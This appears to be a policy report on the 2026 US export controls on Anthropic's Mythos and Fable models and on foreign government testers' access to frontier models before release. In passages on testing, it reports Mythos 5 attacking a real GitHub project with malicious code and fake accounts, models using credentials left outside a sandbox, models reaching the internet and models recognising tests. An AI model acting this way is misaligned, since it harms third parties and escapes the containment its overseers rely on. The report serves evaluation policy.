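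Commerce's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It formally required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in California. The requirement did not restrict American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

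Two weeks of intense daily talks followed, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 again to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained subject to the controls.

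OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that same day. At the government's request, it limited the release to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. No licence requirement applied to OpenAI, but it had just seen its main competitor lose two products. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite "optimal".

Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

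Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, as of 30 June, a set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, while the company was still coordinating with the US government about its other partners, including foreign ones. So foreign partners were still waiting on the government after the licence requirement had ended.

### Was the letter lawful?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Commerce gave. One is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Act also requires the government to consult across agencies and give public notice before it identifies such a technology. In their letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House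 of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had done this and, if not, what entitled it to skip the process.

The other ground is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this some factual basis, but they know of no precedent for applying it to every foreigner. Doing so would also restrict users with no role in military intelligence, such as a hospital in Munich. Commerce could reply that a Chinese agent can open an account from Munich, and that Anthropic has admitted it couldn't tell who its users were. This is a reasonable argument for requiring identity checks, but the same argument would justify cutting off the foreign users of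 almost any online service.

Both grounds also depend on there being an export. When an engineer in Munich asks Fable a question, the parameters stay on the server and only the answer crosses the border. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they don't receive the software's code or underlying technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control to remote access, and critics ask why Congress would need to grant a power that Commerce already had. The bill is the weaker evidence, since legislators often pass laws just to remove a doubt. The opinions matter more because an industry had relied on them for years and Commerce reversed them in a private letter to one company.

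Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers other ways to justify the order. Commerce could treat the model's parameters as the controlled item, which fits the law best but would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any customers. Or it could treat some of the model's answers, such as working code for a cyberattack, as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking all other answers too, including a Kenyan clerk's spreadsheet formulas, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate them from the controlled answers.

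A court nearly had to rule on the order after Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington, DC, on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the order directly covered some of Legion's developers because they were Canadians working in Canada. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and asked the court to cancel the order. Legion would have had difficulty winning, because the Act exempts export decisions from the ordinary rules under which American courts review agencies' actions. It needed to show that Commerce had acted entirely outside its authority.

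Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers. No judge ruled on whether remote use of a model is an export, so Commerce can make the same claim again. Any short ban may end before a court can rule on it.

### The government's reasons

The government had reason to worry about misuse. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept that ability from the public. Anthropic had also disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

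A government that believes a model's safeguards have failed can't spend a month consulting its allies. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon usable and the export control as a last resort. Christakis writes in *The Anthropic episode* that the government also had no better legal tool. No US agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a dangerous drug. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is meant to get things made. Export controls could be used the same afternoon, but they work by distinguishing foreigners from Americans.

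The finding looks much less serious than the response to it suggested. Anthropic tested the Amazon technique on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Christakis also cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the original safeguards and a later version, and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government may have had classified evidence, but it has published none. On the public evidence, a pause of a few days to let CAISI check would have been defensible, but eighteen days without the model was disproportionate.

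The government's motives are also in doubt. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The four House members asked whether Commerce had judged every model by the same standard. A host state would also want to know, because it can't plan around a rule that depends on a company's relations with the White House.

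Nationality was a poor way to judge who was dangerous. Christakis points out that the order covered a French engineer protecting a power grid but not an American cybercriminal.

The intervention led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Both effects reached programmers in Kenya and Japan as a result of talks between one company and one government.

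### What it meant for the host states

According to the public record, the United States neither consulted nor warned its allies. Under the Biden rule, Germany and Japan would have had better terms than Kenya, but the June letter treated all three the same as China. AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, lost access to the models while it was still evaluating them. If the question was whether a jailbreak was serious, AISI was one of the few bodies that could have helped answer it.

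European politicians reacted within hours, and many called the order a "kill switch". In France, politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left took it as proof that the country depended too much on American technology. Thomas Regnier, speaking for the European Commission, said the order showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty and that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK, according to Fortune (2026).

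At the G7 summit in Evian, France, that week, President Macron forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, Newsday reports. He also led talks on giving other countries access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Lutnick used the same phrase in his letter nine days later for a list of organisations in the United States.

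Christakis, a French law professor, thinks talk of a kill switch against Europe was wrong. The administration had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, and Americans lost it too. The foreigners-only wording probably came from the legal tool used, not from any plan to hurt allies. He is probably right about the order of 12 June, but his article appeared on 16 June, before the models began to return. Americans got them back first, and by then the government was choosing who got access and could have included an allied hospital or testing institute.

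The episode itself matters more to a host state than the intention behind it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns of the same effect from the American perspective. If controls are too strict, buyers switch to other suppliers and other countries develop alternatives, even inferior ones. But few countries can afford their own frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski think most should instead negotiate guarantees of access, pool what they have with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve.

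The United States would give up far less with a guarantee for testers than with one for all users. Lutnick's second letter shows that Commerce can exempt named organisations and their foreign staff, so it could have exempted AISI and the EU AI Office on the first day. The export regulations already have an exception for some exports to the agencies of allied governments. The security risk would be small, because these bodies already handle secret material and some had tested the model before its release. Commerce would also have had a second opinion on the jailbreak from people with no stake in its dispute with Anthropic.

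In the settlement, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, computing power for its tests, and quick warning of serious jailbreaks. The company hopes this will start a template for global coordination, but it made these promises only to American agencies. AISI can still test Anthropic's models when the company agrees, but another letter like the first would end that access again.

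## How foreign government testers get access before release

A developer's home government can keep foreign testers from getting access without imposing an export ban. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, two months after Commerce lifted its controls, and did not let AISI test it first. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request had no known legal basis. By November, AISI was again testing Anthropic's models before release.

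A foreign tester needs permission from the developer and, in practice, from the developer's home government. It also needs a secure place to run the model, a version suited to its tests, and enough time to do them. AISI has usually had most of these, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited five months for access to one model.

### Consent, permission and a safe place to test

AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to The Indian Express. The practice is older than its American equivalent. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024, two months before Anthropic signed with the US institute, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to both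 Mythos and Fable before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can stop sending models.

A useful agreement specifies which version of the model the testers get, what tools they can use, how long they have access, and what they may publish. Negotiating these terms again for each model takes staff time on both sides. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) suggests that developers and testers follow common standards instead, and that each developer appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation.

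It is less clear whether the home government must give permission. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes the US scheme under the June executive order as voluntary, so permission isn't formally required. In July, however, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that developers would need explicit government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House denies that it approves releases, and one of its officials told CNBC that companies' participation was voluntary. A foreign government can't easily check which account is right, because the framework is confidential. On 9 September, campaigners asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

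Testers also need a secure place to work. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. The model's first attempts failed, so it attacked a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed, and AISI has since improved its monitoring and its sandboxing (the isolation of a test from outside systems), according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Three other models did so in 0 to 13% of runs.

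An American official who has read about this has good reason to ask how a foreign institute would contain a model, and should ask developers the same question. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during tests that people had misconfigured. A fair security standard would apply to both domestic and foreign testers.

Testers don't necessarily need a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues describe "structured access", in which testers work through a special interface while the parameters stay with the developer. They also list safeguards used in other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, staff screening, and supervised rooms for reading documents. With these measures, a tester in Nairobi could do fairly deep work on a model in California. However, software that lets outsiders examine a model without revealing confidential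 details is still slow and awkward to use at this scale.

### What each kind of access can establish

A tester who has only the public version of a model learns what an ordinary user can get it to do, including through jailbreaks, which are worth finding even after release. But if the model doesn't produce a working cyberattack, the tester can't be sure whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. Request limits may also leave too few results for reliable statistics.

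Early access to the version planned for release lets the tester find jailbreaks while the developer can still fix them. To measure what the model can do, the tester needs a version without safeguards, one that doesn't refuse requests and has no filters. Having both is better because the tester can compare them. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 practice attacks with its safeguards off and 2 with them on. The safeguards are working, but anyone who gets past them has a capable assistant. If the model completes only 3 with its safeguards off, a jailbreak matters much less.

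Charnock and colleagues call all of this "black-box" access, because the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Sometimes the output includes the model's written reasoning, which helps a tester tell a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real failure. Seeing this reasoning has become more important as models get better at recognising tests. Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, produced statements about suspecting a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

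With "grey-box" access, the tester also sees some of the model's internal workings, which might include the probability it gave each possible next word. A tester who sees only the chosen word has to repeat a question many times to learn how close the model came to a dangerous answer, while the probabilities give a steadier estimate from fewer runs. A skilled tester can also use them to work out trade secrets, such as details of the model's size and design.

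"White-box" access lets testers examine and retrain the whole model. They can then check whether a dangerous ability that seems to be missing comes back after a little extra training, which would matter if someone stole the parameters. This probably gives the most accurate picture of the risk, but it also lets a careless or dishonest tester leak more than other kinds of access would.

Internal documents can help testers verify claims that they can't verify just by querying the model, such as a developer's claim that it removed dangerous biology papers from its training data. The developer's own test results show what it has already checked, so outside testers can spend their time on what it missed.

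Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. For a minor update, queries and a little information might be enough. Evaluators would get grey-box access and substantial information for a large jump in ability, and white-box access and nearly all information for a step change. This proposal is sensible, but someone has to decide which updates are minor, and the version number is a poor guide. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities there.

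### Time, and who reads the results

In 2025 AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some outside testers have had more than 20 working days with a model, and others have had no access before release. A team can run its standard tests in a week, but it will struggle to write new ones, fix the faulty ones, and run them again in that time. The lack of time is worst for a host state with unusual concerns. For example, a Kenyan team that wants to test attacks on mobile money would first have to build a copy of a mobile money system, ideally before the model arrives.

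Longer tests take more of the developer's staff time and can delay the model's release, so a host state has to show that it would use the extra weeks well.

After testing, the developer needs the full results to fix the model. The tester's government usually wants them too, and other governments may want at least the main points. The public sometimes gets a summary. In April, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government used AISI's findings in an open letter to business leaders. AISI had found the model substantially more capable of cyberattacks than any it had assessed, and estimated that frontier models' abilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight.

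The letter gave companies a reason to act without giving attackers anything useful. Other findings are harder to share safely. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the international network of testing bodies, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. A working jailbreak would be an obvious candidate for withholding until the developer had fixed it.

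### How the UK lost access and got it back

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the loss of access in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. In the letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

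Anthropic said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek report on Politico's article. This suggests that the company was not deciding on access alone.

The evidence for the White House request comes from unnamed sources. Politico cited a senior US official and one other person, who said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply. The report is plausible, partly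 because the same office joined in asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which also relies on an unnamed source.

The senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had always tested first and finished early enough for AISI to start before release. If so, the change in September was that AISI had to wait until after the release date.

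On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. Reuters could not immediately get comment from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that his government had worked closely with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought together ministers and technology executives.

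Narayan also confirmed on the record that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This was weak evidence of a reversal, because the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan did not say whether the tests of Argon had begun before its release. Better evidence came in November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. AISI had tested the model underlying both before their release, according to Help Net Security.

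AISI therefore missed at least one important model but regained access within about two months. It had no right to demand access in September and still has none. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The EU's five-month wait for Mythos

The European Commission began asking for access to Mythos in the spring, after Anthropic announced the model in April. In early May, Lucilla Sioli, the head of the EU AI Office, told the European Parliament that talks had taken place but had not produced access. Anthropic declined to attend the hearing, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission access to its own new cyber model in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works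 for the company, as LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

At the end of May, Anthropic invited ENISA to join Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos to selected organisations. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people, but the Commission later confirmed it. Members could use Mythos only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. That suits a bank that wants to find holes in its own software, but it was an odd fit for a testing body, which also wants to know how well the model attacks and how easily its safeguards break. It isn't obvious that the defensive terms allow testing of either.

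The two sides then negotiated for months over the type and scope of ENISA's access, and the June export directive made the talks harder. On 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted the controls, the Commission said the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

On 10 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1, which American organisations had been using for nine days, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's release on 3 September.

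The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. If ENISA has the version that Glasswing members use, it can learn what a vetted company could do with the model, but it would need the safeguards turned off to learn what someone who stole the parameters could do.

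Test results also depend on which version of a model is tested. Anthropic ran successive Mythos models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used passwords or files that testers had left outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A European report on Mythos 5 would therefore be a poor guide to the model that American organisations already had.

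Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for ENISA's access, while The Next Web treats it as an early example of the AI Act at work. The timing fits The Next Web's reading, since the Commission's power to demand evaluations took effect on 2 August and Regnier had said in May that the EU would use it if necessary. But the power might not have helped, because it seems to apply only once a model is on the EU market, and Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 mainly to organisations in the United States.

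AISI, which has no legal powers over developers, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, while ENISA got access only afterwards, even though the AI Act was in force. These few cases suggest that early access depends more on whether a developer trusts the testers and finds them useful than on legal powers. AISI had worked with the developers for years, while the AI Office began enforcing the Act with 36 people.

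### Why each government wants to go first

The unnamed US official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before US partners got access to the models, as Mint also reports. Mythos finds previously unknown software flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. A government that gets such a model early can repair its networks before anyone else can use the model to attack them.

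British officials have the same reason. Two pilot projects in the UK government used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to Narayan. In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, forcing it to take some services offline, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A host state can also be harmed before a model is on sale. In September Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission.

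Some American patching helps other countries too. If the US government finds a flaw in a common web server and tells the developers, a hospital in Munich can install the same repair. But if it protects only its own machines and keeps the flaw secret, the hospital stays exposed. Host states have some reason to worry about this, because the NSA, which is central to the American scheme, also spies on foreign networks. Even a published repair doesn't protect systems that only the host state runs.

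The other argument for home review is secrecy. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a version without safeguards could help a tester attack someone, and a foreign government has its own intelligence services. Charnock and colleagues think a leak by outside testers is unlikely and that the right controls can reduce the risk. One of those controls is a record of everything the testers do, but testers have reason to object, because a developer that reads the record can see the test questions and train its next model to pass them. A sensible compromise would be for someone other than the developer to keep the record and open it only if something goes wrong.

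The harm that delayed testing does to the host state depends on the release date. While Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, a criminal in London couldn't simply buy access to it, so AISI could wait a few weeks. If a developer releases a model worldwide on the day the American review ends, the British public gets it as soon as British testers do. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament that missing out on Mythos was no "doomsday", since companies were already repairing their software with weaker models. He was probably right about a single model, but his argument gets weaker each time a new model finds software flaws that the previous one missed.

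A short American head start is therefore reasonable, at least for models with strong hacking abilities. The reported September request went further because it had no known end date.

### What a facilitating home state would do

A facilitator could first set a deadline for its own review. Under the June order, American agencies may already have a model for 30 days before other partners. If foreign testers waited out the 30 days and then took 20 working days, the developer would have to hold back the model for about 58 days. If they started on day 10, everyone could finish by day 38. Access should go ahead after day 10 unless the home government objects in writing and gives a reason. Otherwise, a backlog at a small American office could delay testing by a much larger British one.

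The home state could also clear foreign testers in advance. It would name the institutions, check their staff and test facilities once, and then let any developer work with them. The clearance should cover new versions automatically, or the host state will keep ending up with an outdated model, as ENISA did in September. The home state could still suspend a tester after a leak.

Clearance removes only the home government's objection, and the developer still has to agree. But the US government has influence over that decision that Kenya or Japan lacks. It could ask Anthropic to also give cleared foreign testers some of the help the company promised American agencies in June.

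After its review, the home state should send host governments a short summary. It would include the exact version tested, whether its safeguards were on, a general description of the tests, and a list of what the testers had no time to examine. It would leave out working attacks and the test questions. A German official who read that a model was good at breaking into the control systems of water plants could warn the water companies without knowing how the attack worked. The official could also see from the summary that nobody had tested the model in German.

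None of this would give a host state a say in the American release decision or oblige it to accept the American conclusion. It would still be a large concession for an administration that has called for American developers to keep their models in the country until its own agencies are satisfied. The October reversal suggests that Washington can be persuaded, at least by a close ally whose testers it finds useful.

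### Countries with no testing institute

Most countries have no testers who could be cleared for access. Kenya belongs to the international testing network, but its budget is far smaller than AISI's. A summary of findings is of limited use to a government without specialists to read it.

On 30 November Burnham announced that he was opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The announcement doesn't specify which countries can use the offer or what they will get. The government also cited £500 million in its Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but didn't say how much would go to testing.

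AISI could run tests for other countries. For example, Kenyan specialists could write harmful requests in Swahili and build a working copy of a mobile-money system. AISI would then run the tests in its own secure environment and send back the results. This would give AISI local knowledge it lacks, and Kenya would not need to build a secure facility. AISI could also take on Kenyan staff for a few months, so that someone in Nairobi could judge the next set of results.

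The main obstacle is that AISI doesn't own the models, so its agreements with developers would have to let it test on behalf of another government and share the results. The US government might also object, since it reportedly had doubts about showing new models even to the UK. If AISI lost access again, as it did with Mythos 5.1, Kenya would lose it too.

The United States could fix much of this by extending its clearance of AISI to AISI's guests. It could also offer the same service through CAISI, although the office would need more money and a different attitude to foreign regulation. British help may be better for Kenya, even though it is less secure, because the UK has less commercial interest in the result.

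## What joint tests by several governments have shown

In autumn 2024, government testers from Singapore, Britain and the United States gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems. The Singaporean team scored it at 89.9%, the British team at 94.8% and the American team at 96.4%. The model was already public, so nobody was deciding whether to release it. If it had been a new model with dangerous abilities, a Kenyan official reading the three results would have had to guess which one to believe.

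### Why competent testers get different scores

The maths problems in the international network's first joint exercise came from GSM8K, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams shared their code, read the model's answers together and found two reasons their scores differed. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. If a model writes "so she has 12 apples left" and the software looks for a number after the word "Answer", a correct answer counts as wrong. After the teams fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

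The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7. No team made a mistake. The American score is a better guide to what a determined user can get from the model, and the British score to what a casual user gets.

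The British and American testers reported scores more than nine points apart, with margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points respectively. Such margins usually account for chance, such as which questions happened to be in the test, but not for the testers' own choices.

Test results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Testers of hacking skills often let a model try each task ten times and count the task as solved if any attempt works, because a real attacker can also keep trying. This measure is called Pass@10. A model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a task has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so two testers could accurately report 20% and 89% for the same model.

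### The American and British tests of unreleased models

The United States and the UK agreed to work together in a memorandum of April 2024, before the network existed. Their two institutes planned to build a common approach to testing, share information about models' capabilities and risks, and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The announcement did not mention joint tests of unreleased models.

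Joint tests followed within months because the developers agreed to them. In June, AISI shared its results on the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute. That autumn, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. Newer models have long surpassed these two, so the scores are out of date, but they show what happens when two governments examine the same model.

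The US and UK AI Safety Institutes each ran their own tests on the upgraded Sonnet during a limited period of access, and shared their first findings with Anthropic before the release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the UK institute used 47 hacking challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the challenges that a technically skilled non-expert could do, compared with 82% for the older Sonnet, and 36% of those at the next level, compared with 29%. The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. The upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of them and the best older model solved 35%, a difference of one challenge.

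The American institute also tested the new Sonnet on biology. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the model did slightly better than human experts when it could write and run Python programs and significantly worse when it could not, so a test without that tool would have underestimated it. The British institute tested biology too but did not publish its findings, so other governments could read only the American results.

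The US and UK results for o1 appear to contradict each other. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), o1 solved 45% of the Cybench challenges in the US tests, against 35% for the best comparison model. In the UK tests, it solved 79% of the easiest tasks, against 90% for the best comparison model, and both solved 46% at the next level of difficulty. A government with only the US results would have thought o1 was better at hacking than the comparison models, while the UK results alone would have suggested it was no better and perhaps worse.

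Both findings can be true, because the institutes used different tasks. The samples were also small. The gap in the American institute's results was four challenges out of 40, and the standard error on a score of 45% is about eight points at that sample size. Counting every attempt separately, instead of only the best of ten, lowered o1's score to 35%.

Another problem was that OpenAI had supplied an early version of o1 without all the safeguards planned for release, and it often made errors when calling software tools or formatting its answers. The testers adapted their own software to help the model recover from these errors, but warned that a version better trained to use tools might score higher. In both reports, the institutes wrote that their results did not show whether the model was safe to release.

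The two institutes seem to have published no joint report on an unreleased model since then, though they have written a paper together on how to analyse test logs. The two tests still set a useful precedent because two governments examined the same unreleased model, compared findings and shared them with the developer while it could still act on them.

### Ten languages and unreliable graders

In its second exercise, which it presented in Paris in February 2025, the network tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise, which used two open-weight models that were already public, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Singapore ran the tests in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu, and another AI model graded the answers.

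The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that automated grades looked fairly similar across languages. When experts in each language checked the grades, they found discrepancies in several languages, especially those with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A tester who trusted the automated grades could have reported that the safeguards held up about as well in Telugu as in English. The human reviewers had detailed guides but still found that people could reasonably judge the same answer differently, even within one language.

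For the cybersecurity part, the teams applied what they had learned from the pilot and agreed in advance on the prompts, ten attempts per task, a limit of 100 messages and a single testing program, AISI's Inspect. This saved them much of the work of reconciling results.

### Testing agents

In July 2025 the network published its third and largest exercise, on AI agents. Participants came from nine members, not including the United States, although the exercise used the US office's version of Cybench.

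One group, led by Singapore, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. It gave 156 tasks in each of nine languages to two models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one, both of which seem to have been publicly available. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, so a country without a large testing institute can write part of a test.

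*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% and 23%. These low rates partly reflect a broad definition of failure, which included refusing a harmless request and, on some tasks, being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. An incompetent agent could therefore fail a safety test without doing anything dangerous, and a government that defined failure more narrowly would have published a much higher pass rate for the same behaviour.

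The teams had to translate the agents' tools as well as their instructions, and sometimes they changed a name in one but not the other, which broke the tool. A low score in Hindi might therefore be partly due to translation errors. Each result also came from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

Humans often disagreed with the two AI models that graded the agents. Depending on the language, they disagreed with one grader on 15% to 36% of tasks and with the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The graders were usually too lenient. In one task, they classed a user's request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the humans. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* concludes that such graders cannot yet reliably replace people for this work.

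The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cybersecurity part on two other models, both open. They began with identical settings and then changed them one at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the score most. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. This is reassuring after the pilot, though the teams tried only a few variations.

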